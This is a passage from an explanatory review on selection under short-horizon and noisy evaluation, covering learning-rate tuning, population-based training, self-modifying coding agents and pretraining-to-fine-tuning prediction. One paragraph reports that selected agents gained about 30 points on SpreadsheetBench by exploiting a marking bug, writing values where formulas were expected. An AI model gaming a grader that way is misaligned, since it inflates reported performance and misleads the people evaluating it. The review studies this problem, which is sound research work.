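Lowering the learning rate in machine learning can have an effect similar to the losers' topA mutation. The learning rate sets how far each step of gradient descent moves the weights. Lowering it usually brings a quick improvement, but doing so too soon leaves the model worse at the end of training. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) explains this with a model called the noisy quadratic.

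Picture the loss as a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Each batch of training examples gives a slightly wrong idea of where the bottom lies, so large steps make the weights bounce from side to side. Small steps calm the bouncing and the loss drops at once, but they also slow the journey along the floor, where most of the remaining improvement may lie. In the model, the expected loss is

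L = ½ × Σ hᵢ (E[θᵢ²] + σᵢ²)

where θᵢ is the distance from the best setting in direction i, hᵢ is how sharply the loss curves in that direction, and σᵢ² is the variance of the noise.

In an example with just two directions, the first has a curvature of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and the second has a curvature of 0.01 and no noise. Each direction initially adds 0.5 to the loss above its unavoidable minimum. One run uses a learning rate of 0.1 throughout, and another uses 0.5 for 500 steps and then 0.1 for 20 more.

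| Learning rate | Excess loss after 20 steps | After 500 steps | After 520 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.5, then 0.1 for the last 20 steps | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

A laboratory that compared the two runs after 20 steps would keep the first and finish with more than six times the excess loss of the second. The laboratory would be comparing the runs on the same loss it wants to reduce, so the error comes from measuring too early rather than from using a poor proxy.

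Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 directions for 250 steps. Choosing the learning rate and momentum at each step to minimise the loss after the next one gave a final loss of 63.86. Choosing them to minimise the final loss gave 4.25, and the best fixed settings gave 42.19. They then tuned a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When they chose its learning-rate schedule by the loss after 100 steps, its training loss at 20,000 steps was over a thousand times higher than with a schedule chosen for 20,000 steps. The gap in classification errors was smaller.

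Wu and colleagues gave the tuning program plenty of time so that weak tuning couldn't explain the bad results. In some early trials, a poor tuner had got stuck at settings that happened to work well, and they warn that improving such a tuner would make the trained network worse. Optimizing harder for a score measured too early does damage, much as optimizing harder for an inaccurate proxy does.

### Population-based training

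Population-based training, introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), applies the same kind of early judgement to many networks at once. The networks train side by side, each with its own settings. At regular intervals, the program overwrites poor performers with copies of better ones and slightly alters the copied settings. In the paper's experiments, results on Atari games improved as the population grew, and the learning-rate schedule the method found for machine translation was more aggressive than the hand-designed one.

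Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found that a large population did not prevent this problem. They trained 50 networks at a time to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Whenever a network lowered its learning rate, its accuracy jumped and the others soon copied it, so the learning rate fell from the start of training. The resulting schedules gave 71.7% accuracy on the test images, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand.

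Their correction, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. One group competes on current accuracy as before. A parent group trains with other settings, and its networks compete on how well their weights respond to the first group's settings:

1. An extra worker, called an evaluator, copies the weights of a network in the parent group.
2. It trains them with the settings of the best network in the accuracy-driven group.
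3. The program compares evaluators over the stretch where their accuracies are similar, and gives the parent a higher score if its copy improves faster.
4. If the copy improves significantly faster than the network whose settings it borrowed, that network takes over the copy's weights.

FIRE PBT can keep a network with a high learning rate despite mediocre accuracy, if its weights improve quickly once the rate is lowered. Its schedules reached 76.5% accuracy, nearly matching the hand-tuned schedule. The method requires extra computation, since Dalibard and Jaderberg used three evaluators for every four networks in the parent groups.

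Population-based training assumes that, of two networks with similar performance and similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) calls that assumption quite strong and argues that the best guide to long-term performance is long-term performance itself. Its method splits 32 simulated robot controllers into four groups. The fastest group selects after every million training steps, and the slowest after every 50 million. If a controller from a slower group beats a low-ranked one in a faster group, the faster group copies both its weights and its settings. If a controller from a faster group beats a low-ranked one in a slower group, the slower group copies only the weights, because the settings may have been tuned for short-term gains. The paper reports better long-term performance than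 ordinary population-based training, which can eventually fall behind a random search over settings.

### Looking back from the winners

A history of great discoveries cannot show that people must stop aiming at ambitious goals to reach them, because it leaves out the odd, low-scoring ideas that led nowhere. Without those, nobody can say whether such ideas were good bets. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* comes close to claiming that people must stop aiming at ambitious goals. It argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps guide a search, and offers as indirect support the claim that great discoveries often did not come from pursuing an objective.

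Suppose a laboratory has 100 candidates. The current leader has a 20% chance of being the ancestor of the eventual success, and each of the other 99 has a chance of about 0.8%. There is then about an 80% chance that the success will descend from a candidate that isn't currently leading. But the leader is still about 25 times as likely as any other candidate to be the ancestor, so a laboratory with room for only one should keep the leader. The high chance that the ancestor is one of the others is a reason to keep several candidates, perhaps in an archive of diverse solutions, but not a reason to prefer low scorers.

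The bacterial replay experiment is stronger evidence than a history of discoveries because Woods and colleagues restarted evolution from both types the same number of times. But they chose the clones knowing which lineage had won, so their result shows that the current leader can have worse prospects but doesn't show how often this happens.

Selecting on present performance can also improve the ability to adapt later. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then began selecting for a new colour. The strongly selected proteins folded more reliably, so they tolerated more mutations and acquired the new colour faster. The same review describes bacteria that had to switch repeatedly between two ways of life, in which one lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that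 mutated easily and let it switch back and forth. Selection favoured this ability because the bacteria needed it repeatedly, whereas a laboratory that selects once for a single test does not select for the ability to change.

Picking the current best works very well on smooth problems, where small improvements lead all the way to the best solution. Frans and colleagues included a puzzle in which each 1 in a string adds two points. Selecting on score brought the whole population to the maximum of 32, while selecting on novelty left the average at 15.8, about the same as random selection. The comparison is somewhat unfair to novelty search, because this version kept no archive and the researchers measured the average of the final population instead of the best string found during the run. In Wu and colleagues' model, choosing each learning rate for the next step alone is also optimal if there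 is no noise, or if the noise and the curvature are the same in every direction.

A laboratory would therefore like to know in advance which kind of problem it faces. Frans and colleagues trained a small neural network to do the selecting. It learned to favour high scores on the smooth puzzle, and unusual strings early and high scores later on the deceptive one. It reached a score of 32 on both. Training required feedback from up to 200,000 complete evolutionary runs for each puzzle, which took a few hours on a laptop because each candidate was only 16 digits long. A developer choosing among early checkpoints of a large language model can train very few of them to the end.

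## What do self-improving coding agents show about selecting on benchmark scores?

A coding agent is a language model plus a program that gives it instructions and tools and lets it read, write and run code. Because that program is also code, the agent can rewrite it to produce a modified version of itself. Researchers can test every version, record its parent, and compare each agent's score with its descendants' scores. The language model's weights stay fixed, so following a lineage for many generations takes far less compute than repeatedly training a model.

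### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Their system then repeated this cycle 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The chance of picking an agent is roughly proportional to its benchmark score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
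2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to make a child.
3. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, and gives more tasks to children that look strong.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, where an agent has to change an existing Python project to carry out an instruction, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

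The system did better than two reduced versions of itself. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so improvements in coding couldn't improve later modifications. The other had no archive and always modified the newest agent. The second comparison fits the idea that weak agents can lead to stronger ones, but it doesn't test selection on score. A search that always modifies its newest agent builds on every bad edit, so the archive may have helped only by letting the system return to earlier agents. Always modifying the top scorer might have worked just as well.

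Zhang and colleagues let the benchmark score influence which agents became parents because modifying an agent is a coding task. They assumed that a better coder would also be better at improving itself.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by examining the family trees of agents produced by running three systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM); the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies the highest scorer so far; and their own Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which judges a parent by its descendants. For each agent, they correlated the number the system uses to choose parents with the best score among the agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself.

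| System | SWE-bench, unweighted | SWE-bench, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (own score) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM (own score) | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| HGM (descendants) | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The weighted figures count agents with more test results more heavily. All the correlations for an agent's own score are positive, so high scorers tended to have better descendants. But the correlations are weak enough that the top scorer would often be the wrong parent to choose. Wang and colleagues call this the Metaproductivity–Performance Mismatch.

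HGM relies on a quantity called clade metaproductivity (CMP). A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. If U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and the search returns the agent with the highest U, then

CMP(a) = E[the highest U in a's clade when the budget runs out]

Nobody can observe this while the search is still running, so HGM estimates it from the test results so far:

estimate of CMP(a) = passes in a's clade / (passes + failures in a's clade)

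The estimate is an average, but CMP depends on the best agent in the clade. HGM reduces the difference by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. A clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones can still get a low estimate.

Here is a small family tree with invented numbers. Agents A and B each have two children, and every agent has taken 50 tests.

| Agent | Passed | Passed in its clade | Estimated CMP |
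|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 (60%) | 65 of 150 | 43% |
| A's first child | 17 (34%) | 17 of 50 | 34% |
| A's second child | 18 (36%) | 18 of 50 | 36% |
| B | 25 (50%) | 81 of 150 | 54% |
| B's first child | 27 (54%) | 27 of 50 | 54% |
| B's second child | 29 (58%) | 29 of 50 | 58% |

SICA would modify A again because A has the highest score, 60%, even though both of its children did much worse. HGM would usually modify an agent from B's line instead. If the next child in that line solves 66% of tasks and nothing else improves, it will be the best agent in B's line, while the best in A's line will still be A, at 60%.

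HGM uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each agent from a distribution around its estimate and picks the agent with the highest draw. The more test results an agent's clade has, the narrower the agent's distribution. Early in a run, if HGM had to choose between A and B alone, it would pick B about 97% of the time. If it used the agents' own scores instead of their clades' results, it would pick A about 84% of the time. The distributions also narrow as the budget runs down, so HGM explores less towards the end.

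The earlier systems test each child as soon as they create it. At each step, HGM either creates a new agent or tests an existing one again, and it creates one whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, or fewer than 15 tests per agent on average. An agent's own score is very noisy with so few tests, so pooling results across a clade helps even if the pooled score doesn't predict long-term potential. Early scores were also biased upwards, because easy tasks finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tests before their scores dropped quickly, and the bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

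### What the theorem proves

The original Gödel Machine is a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Nobody can produce such proofs for real coding agents, but Wang and colleagues show that someone who knew every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as the machine, under these assumptions:

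- Only the performance of the final agent counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so earlier tests don't affect later results.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

The proof also assumes a known, finite budget and full knowledge of how to calculate utility. In this setting, the machine holds only a parent and its newest child. It keeps one to modify and can never return to the other. The final agent must come from the kept agent's clade, so the kept agent's CMP is the expected result of the whole search. The machine therefore only has to keep the agent with the higher CMP.

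The theorem doesn't establish how close the pooled pass rate is to the true CMP. HGM also works in a different setting, because it keeps the whole tree and can return to any agent. Modifying one agent can therefore affect the result even if the final agent comes from another line. Wang and colleagues define a global metaproductivity for this case but consider it too broad to estimate.

### Results and computing cost

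Wang and colleagues gave each system the same starting agent and a limit of 800 task evaluations.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM came first on both benchmarks, but on SWE-bench it solved only two more tasks than DGM, 34 against 32. The table has one result per system and no error bars, and SICA broke down on SWE-bench after 360 evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute HGM's saving in CPU-hours to running tests and modifications in parallel, with a new job starting as soon as a processor is free, so the saving isn't evidence that HGM chose better parents.

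In a larger run with 8,000 evaluations, HGM raised a stronger starting agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The score also rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, none of which were among those 500, so at least some of the improvement carried over to tasks not used for selection. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, scored 39.6% with the same language model. The larger run didn't include DGM or SICA for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much HGM's way of choosing parents contributed to the improvement.

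### Selecting on noisy scores

A system can also choose the wrong parent because a worse agent got lucky on the test. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in systems that improve an agent's instructions, memory notes or surrounding program while the language model stays fixed. In one experiment, they generated 100 skills, which are short documents of advice for an agent, and tried each on 11 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The selector was given only the result of the first attempt with each skill on a task. They used at least seven further attempts to measure independently how good the skill was.

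Choosing between two skills by their results on the first attempt picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that read the full record of the attempt did no better, at 45.4% to 49.0%. Among skills that did better than no skill on the first attempt, an estimated 62.1% were harmful, compared with 30.5% of the whole pool. The 62.1% estimate is very uncertain, so selection may not have been worse than chance.

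One attempt gives only a pass or a fail. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time with one skill and 50% with another, comparing one attempt with each identifies the better skill 55% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. Comparing sixteen attempts with each raises this to about 72%. The 49.7% figure therefore applies to selection on very little evidence, and a score from 60 tasks should be more reliable.

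Zeng and colleagues argue that these systems stall because they can't identify improvements, not because they fail to propose them. In a second pool of 100 skills, the average success rate was 49.2%, while picking the best skill for each task gave an estimated 61.8%. Most of that gap comes from noise. When they simulated pools of equally good skills, the apparent best still reached 58.4%, because the highest of 100 noisy estimates is nearly always too high. The remaining 3.4 points suggest that some skills really were better.

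The errors accumulate when a system selects repeatedly. Zeng and colleagues retested every version from 16 runs of two methods on Terminal-Bench. The methods' own scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points, but on retesting, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. This is the winner's curse, in which the top scorer on a noisy test has probably been lucky, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

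Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, set a limit on this effect. If a system keeps the highest of K scores and random error has standard deviation s, the winner's score is on average too high by at most

s √(2 ln K)

The formula holds for errors that are normally distributed or have similarly thin tails. It follows because the winner's error can't exceed the largest error in the group. On the travel-planning benchmark, scored from 0 to 1, a single run had an s of about 0.023. With 10 to 30 candidates, the limit is 0.05 to 0.06, as large as some of the improvements the tests were meant to detect. Averaging four runs for each candidate halves the limit.

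When the winning agents were retested, their scores fell with a small language model but not, on average, with a larger one. In three rounds with the small model, the winners' scores fell from 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 to 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305. These drops are larger than we would expect from picking the better of two candidates, so they are probably unusually bad cases or partly due to other changes between tests. With the larger model, the winners' scores went from 0.380, 0.379 and 0.374 to 0.377, 0.366 and 0.390.

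A lucky score also makes a system more likely to reject later improvements. In an early run by Tian and colleagues, one version's inflated score led the system to reject the next eight candidates, although all were within noise of it. They now retest each winner before comparing new candidates with it. With retesting and four runs per candidate, their system raised the small model's score on unseen tasks from 0.164 to 0.297. Zeng and colleagues also got better results by averaging 16 attempts instead of using one. The average final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best from 64.8% to 72.7%, but validation took 16 times as much computation.

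Noise also makes selection more likely to favour shortcuts. A noisy test misses small improvements, but a trick that works on most tasks produces a gain large enough to detect. On SpreadsheetBench, the marking program read formulas as empty cells, so an agent could gain about 30 points by writing values instead. Zeng and colleagues examined large reported gains on 12 benchmarks and found that adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. Where they could fix the marking, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

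### Could noise explain the mismatch?

Noise is probably part of the reason an agent's score correlates only weakly with its descendants' scores. The correction that wheat breeders use gives a rough estimate of its effect. If random error has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, about what Zeng and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench, and the agents' true scores have the same standard deviation, then error accounts for half the variance in measured scores. Assuming the best descendants' scores are equally noisy, the correction raises SICA's correlation on SWE-bench from 0.44 to 0.89, which means noise would explain most of the mismatch. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points instead, the corrected correlation is only about 0.56.

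The weighted correlations are weak evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. Giving more weight to well-tested agents should raise a correlation that noise has lowered, but for DGM on SWE-bench it reduced the correlation from 0.41 to 0.29. The evidence is weak because DGM gives extra tests to agents that already look strong, and a correlation is often lower among candidates with similar scores.

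Wang and colleagues' measure of potential may also exaggerate the mismatch. An agent's descendants include all its children's descendants, so its best-descendant score can never be lower than theirs. Early agents therefore do well on this measure even if they are weak. In a single line of agents scoring 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%, the first three all have a best descendant at 55%. They have the same measured potential despite their different scores, even though choosing the highest scorer as the next parent would have been right every time.

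HGM's correlations are also stronger partly because it uses different evidence. To keep the outcome out of the prediction, Wang and colleagues removed the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, then used the results from its other branches. This shows that results from one branch of an agent's descendants help predict results in another. HGM doesn't have this evidence for a new agent with no children, so it has only the agent's own score.

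A replay experiment like the one Woods and colleagues ran with bacteria could show whether selection favors the wrong agent because scores are noisy or because current performance is a poor guide to how good an agent's descendants will be. Researchers would test two agents until their scores were precise, then produce the same number of descendants from each, repeating the process several times. If the lower scorer still produced better descendants, the error would come from selecting on current performance rather than from noisy scores.

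### Changing how agents modify themselves

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at improving itself. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, won't necessarily get better at editing its own code. DGM also relied on a fixed procedure to turn test logs into instructions for the next change. A hyperagent combines the part that performs the task with the part that makes modifications, and it can edit both.

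The team used hyperagents developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to create agents that grade Olympiad-level mathematics. The hyperagents remained effective at this new task, and nearly all the benefit came from the part of them that makes modifications. This is more direct evidence that an agent's ability to improve can differ from its ability at a task. But in the main experiments, the system still chose parents by task performance and number of working children. A better way of making modifications could therefore spread only if it led to agents with higher task scores.

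*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's method of choosing parents but changes the evidence an agent sees when it modifies itself. Earlier systems showed the agent a record of one attempt, usually a failure. This system can also show the agent its attempts at two different tasks, which helps distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure, or show it how an agent from another lineage handled the same task.

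Part of their case for this is a simulation in which an agent has L components, d of them faulty, and a task succeeds only if the k components it uses all work. The agent's chance of solving a task is ((L − d)/L)^k. With 100 components, 20 of them faulty, and three components per task, that is about 51%. The agent with the higher true score always has fewer faults left to repair, so a weaker agent never has better prospects. This means the simulation can't test whether selecting on score is short-sighted, though it can show the value of better evidence for each edit.

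On Polyglot, the system raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available language model, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. Noise alone can't plausibly explain a gain that large. The resulting program scored 96.9% when Liu and colleagues used it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Polyglot wasn't among the 12 benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues checked for shortcuts, so their audit can't show how much of Qwen's gain reflects better programming.

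## Does a better score after one stage of training mean a better model after the next?

Most developers, unlike the teams behind self-modifying agents, train the language model's weights, and they usually start each stage from the version that scored best at the end of the previous one. Several teams have tested this practice by taking many versions of a model through the next stage and comparing the results.

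### Longer pretraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pretraining run of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on requests paired with good responses, a process called instruction tuning, and chose the best learning rate for each. Before this tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining always scored better. After it, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall performance had fallen to that of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

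They call this catastrophic overtraining. It appeared past about 2.5 trillion tokens of pretraining with two instruction datasets. When they instead trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, the image scores kept improving with more pretraining, but the later checkpoints lost more of their ability with text. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the later checkpoints scored lower than earlier ones.

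The 3-trillion-token checkpoint had seen more text than the 2.3-trillion-token one, but it also had a lower learning rate, because pretraining runs normally lower the rate as they go. That might have made it harder to fine-tune. To rule this out, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

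They then added random noise to the finished weights, as a simple stand-in for any later change. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer, an effect the paper calls progressive sensitivity. Early in pretraining, a model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so its error after the noise falls. Later, its sensitivity grows faster than it improves, so the error rises. The larger the noise, the earlier in pretraining this rise begins.

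A simplified network with two linear layers shows why the curve turns. This network learns patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ removes σ² from the loss, but it also gives the noise something more to distort. If the layers have width d and the noise has standard deviation γ, learning the pattern changes the loss after noise by

2dγ²σ − σ²

With a width of 100 and noise of 0.1, the first term is 2σ. Learning a pattern of strength 5 then lowers the noisy loss by 15, and learning one of strength 3 lowers it by 3. Learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1, though it would lower the loss of an undisturbed network. Long pretraining keeps adding weak patterns, and any large enough change to the weights adds more loss through these patterns than learning them removed.

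Fine-tuning the small models at a fixed learning rate produced the same U-shaped curve. A lower learning rate does less damage to what the model already learned, but the model may also learn less of the new task. Springer and colleagues therefore chose the learning rate that worked best on the new task, as a developer would. Even then, beyond a certain point, more pretraining left the fine-tuned models worse at predicting general text on four of six datasets, and worse at the new task on two.

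These experiments show that overtraining can do harm even when the learning-rate schedule doesn't contribute. They don't show how much the schedule contributed to the result for OLMo-1B, which comes from a single pretraining run. The effect also didn't appear in models with seven billion weights and up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Those models had seen about 430 tokens per weight, while OLMo-1B had seen about 2,500 when its decline began. If the onset depends on this ratio, a seven-billion-weight model would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues don't settle whether it does, but the question matters in practice for small models, since Llama 3's eight-billion-weight model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight.

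### Weight decay

Developers also use the pretraining loss to choose settings other than how long to pretrain. One is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The fraction removed is the learning rate times the weight decay, so at a learning rate of 0.001 the usual value of 0.1 shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step. Han, Bordt and colleagues studied this setting in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026). They pretrained five groups of models that differed within each group only in weight decay, fine-tuned them all, and looked for the value that did best after each stage.

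| Model | Tokens per weight | Best weight decay by pretraining loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last column comes from six reasoning tasks. In four of the five groups, a laboratory that chose weight decay by pretraining loss would have set it too low. The clearest case is the longest-trained group, where the model with a weight decay of 0.1 had the lowest pretraining loss (2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0) but did noticeably worse than the other two after fine-tuning.

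Han and colleagues describe this as a difference in plasticity, a trained network's ability to learn something new, which researchers have mostly studied in networks that learn one task after another. Looking for reasons, they found that when models were trained with more weight decay, a simple classifier could identify the topic or mood of a text more accurately from their internal activations. These models also fitted their training text less closely. Either difference might make a model easier to retrain, but the evidence for both is correlational.

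Within most groups, models with lower pretraining loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning, although no group had more than ten models. The best value after fine-tuning also fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as OLMo 2's pretraining lengthened. Han and colleagues warn that in very large models trained for far longer, the benefit of lower pretraining loss may outweigh that of plasticity.

### Choosing among pretrained models of the same size

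Developers often compare pretrained models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Perplexity tracks later performance well when models grow larger. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) asked in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* whether it can also rank models of the same size. They made 50 variants of a one-billion-weight model by training it on another 100 billion tokens with different objectives, data mixtures and filters. They then fine-tuned all 50 and checked whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning correctly predicted the better model in each of the 1,225 pairs.

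| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense questions | Questions with documents supplied | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity at filling gaps in a text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Accuracy with five examples, documents supplied | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Perplexity did worse than a coin toss, and a laboratory that always chose the model with the worse perplexity would have been right 62% to 67% of the time. The make-up of the pool probably explains much of this. Some variants trained on predicting the next token, which ordinary perplexity measures, and others trained on filling gaps, which earlier work had found useful preparation for fine-tuning. Perplexity would favour the variants trained on next-token prediction. A laboratory whose candidates all trained on the same objective might see a less extreme result.

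Combining five measurements in a trained classifier raised the accuracy to between 73% and 75% on models it hadn't seen. The classifier was more reliable when the two models ended up far apart in performance, and Zeng and colleagues suggest using it to filter out weak candidates.

### From supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the next step, using more than a million GPU hours. They write that separate teams at large companies often handle SFT and RL, and each works to improve its own score. They trained three open models with SFT on worked solutions to mathematics problems, varying the number of examples, how often the model saw each one, and which examples they used. They then trained every version with RL, in runs of up to five days. They scored each version before and after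 RL on seven mathematics benchmarks, averaging its pass@1 over 64 attempts.

For Llama 3's eight-billion-parameter model, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variance in the score after RL, a correlation of about 0.66. This is stronger than any of the correlations between a coding agent's own score and its best descendant's. Choosing by the SFT score often picks the wrong version, but in the bell-curve model it would capture about two thirds of the improvement that a perfect predictor could deliver.

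Repeating the same examples was one reason SFT scores wrongly predicted scores after RL. With Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion weights, SFT scores kept improving for up to four passes through the data, but scores after RL stopped improving after two. In another comparison, eight passes took four times as much computation as two and gave a better SFT score, but a visibly worse score after RL. Qwen3's model with four billion weights did much better after SFT than before it, yet more SFT made its final result worse. But some repetition helped. In most experiments, two passes through half of the examples gave better results than one pass through all of them, both before and after RL.

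Short examples were another cause. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but left the model significantly worse after RL. Kang and colleagues point out that short solutions are close to what the model would have written anyway, so it learns them quickly but gains less of the reasoning that RL can build on. This matters because several popular methods for selecting SFT data favour examples that are already natural or easy for the model.

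Noise can't explain most of this mismatch. Averaging over 64 attempts on seven benchmarks leaves little random error in the SFT score. Kang and colleagues also found two measurements, taken before RL, that predict the results after RL very well, which would be impossible if luck decided those results. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the actual result, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

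| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is the model's loss on solutions from the SFT dataset that it didn't train on. As the model makes more passes over its training data, this loss starts to rise while the benchmark score is still improving, because the model is memorising its examples. Held-out loss can't be used to compare models trained on different datasets, since some datasets are harder to predict than others.

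Pass@64 doesn't have this limitation, but it takes many attempts to measure. Kang and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of answers, c is how many were correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is therefore the share of possible selections that contain no correct answer. A problem that the model solves in 4 of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 1.6% and a pass@64 of about 69%.

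The correlations cover only two models. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of this part of the study because all its versions finished RL with similar scores, however much they differed after SFT. All the tests were in mathematics, so they are little evidence of how well pass@64 would predict a model's usefulness for other kinds of work.

### Coverage

Pass@64 predicts well because GRPO, the RL method that Kang and colleagues used, needs the model to answer a question correctly at least some of the time. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question once in 50 attempts will sometimes produce an answer worth reinforcing, while one that solves it once in a million attempts almost never will, even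 though both have a pass@1 close to zero.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes a theoretical version of this idea, the coverage principle, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Coverage is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to high-quality responses. Chen and colleagues argue that coverage, and not the pretraining loss alone, determines how well later training and search can recover good answers. If p is the probability of a good response to some question, then the chance of finding one in k independent attempts is

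1 − (1 − p)^k

Two models can have the same loss but different coverage. Suppose each question has one good response, and the loss is the average of −log p over the questions, where p is the model's chance of giving the good response. Model A has a 1% chance on each question. Model B has a 50% chance on half of the questions and a 0.02% chance on the rest.

| | Loss | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@500 |
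|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.6 | 1% | 47% | 99% |
| Model B | 4.6 | 25% | 51% | 55% |

Loss doesn't distinguish model A from model B, and pass@1 strongly favours B. At pass@64 the two look about equal. But if an RL run makes 500 attempts per question, A will produce a good answer to nearly every question, and B to only a little over half. The right k for pass@k depends on how many attempts the training will make.

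Qu also proposes measuring whether a model has each skill that a solution requires. A model might have all of them and still never combine them, and that problem would need a different remedy from a missing skill. To test this, Qu taught small language models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The test problems combined two to four operations, such as turning 41872 into 18724 and then into 48724. Qu gave some models worked examples of such combinations, then trained every model with the same RL. All the models in this table performed each operation almost perfectly on its own.

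| Model | Combined examples seen | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% | 18% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 48% | 50% |

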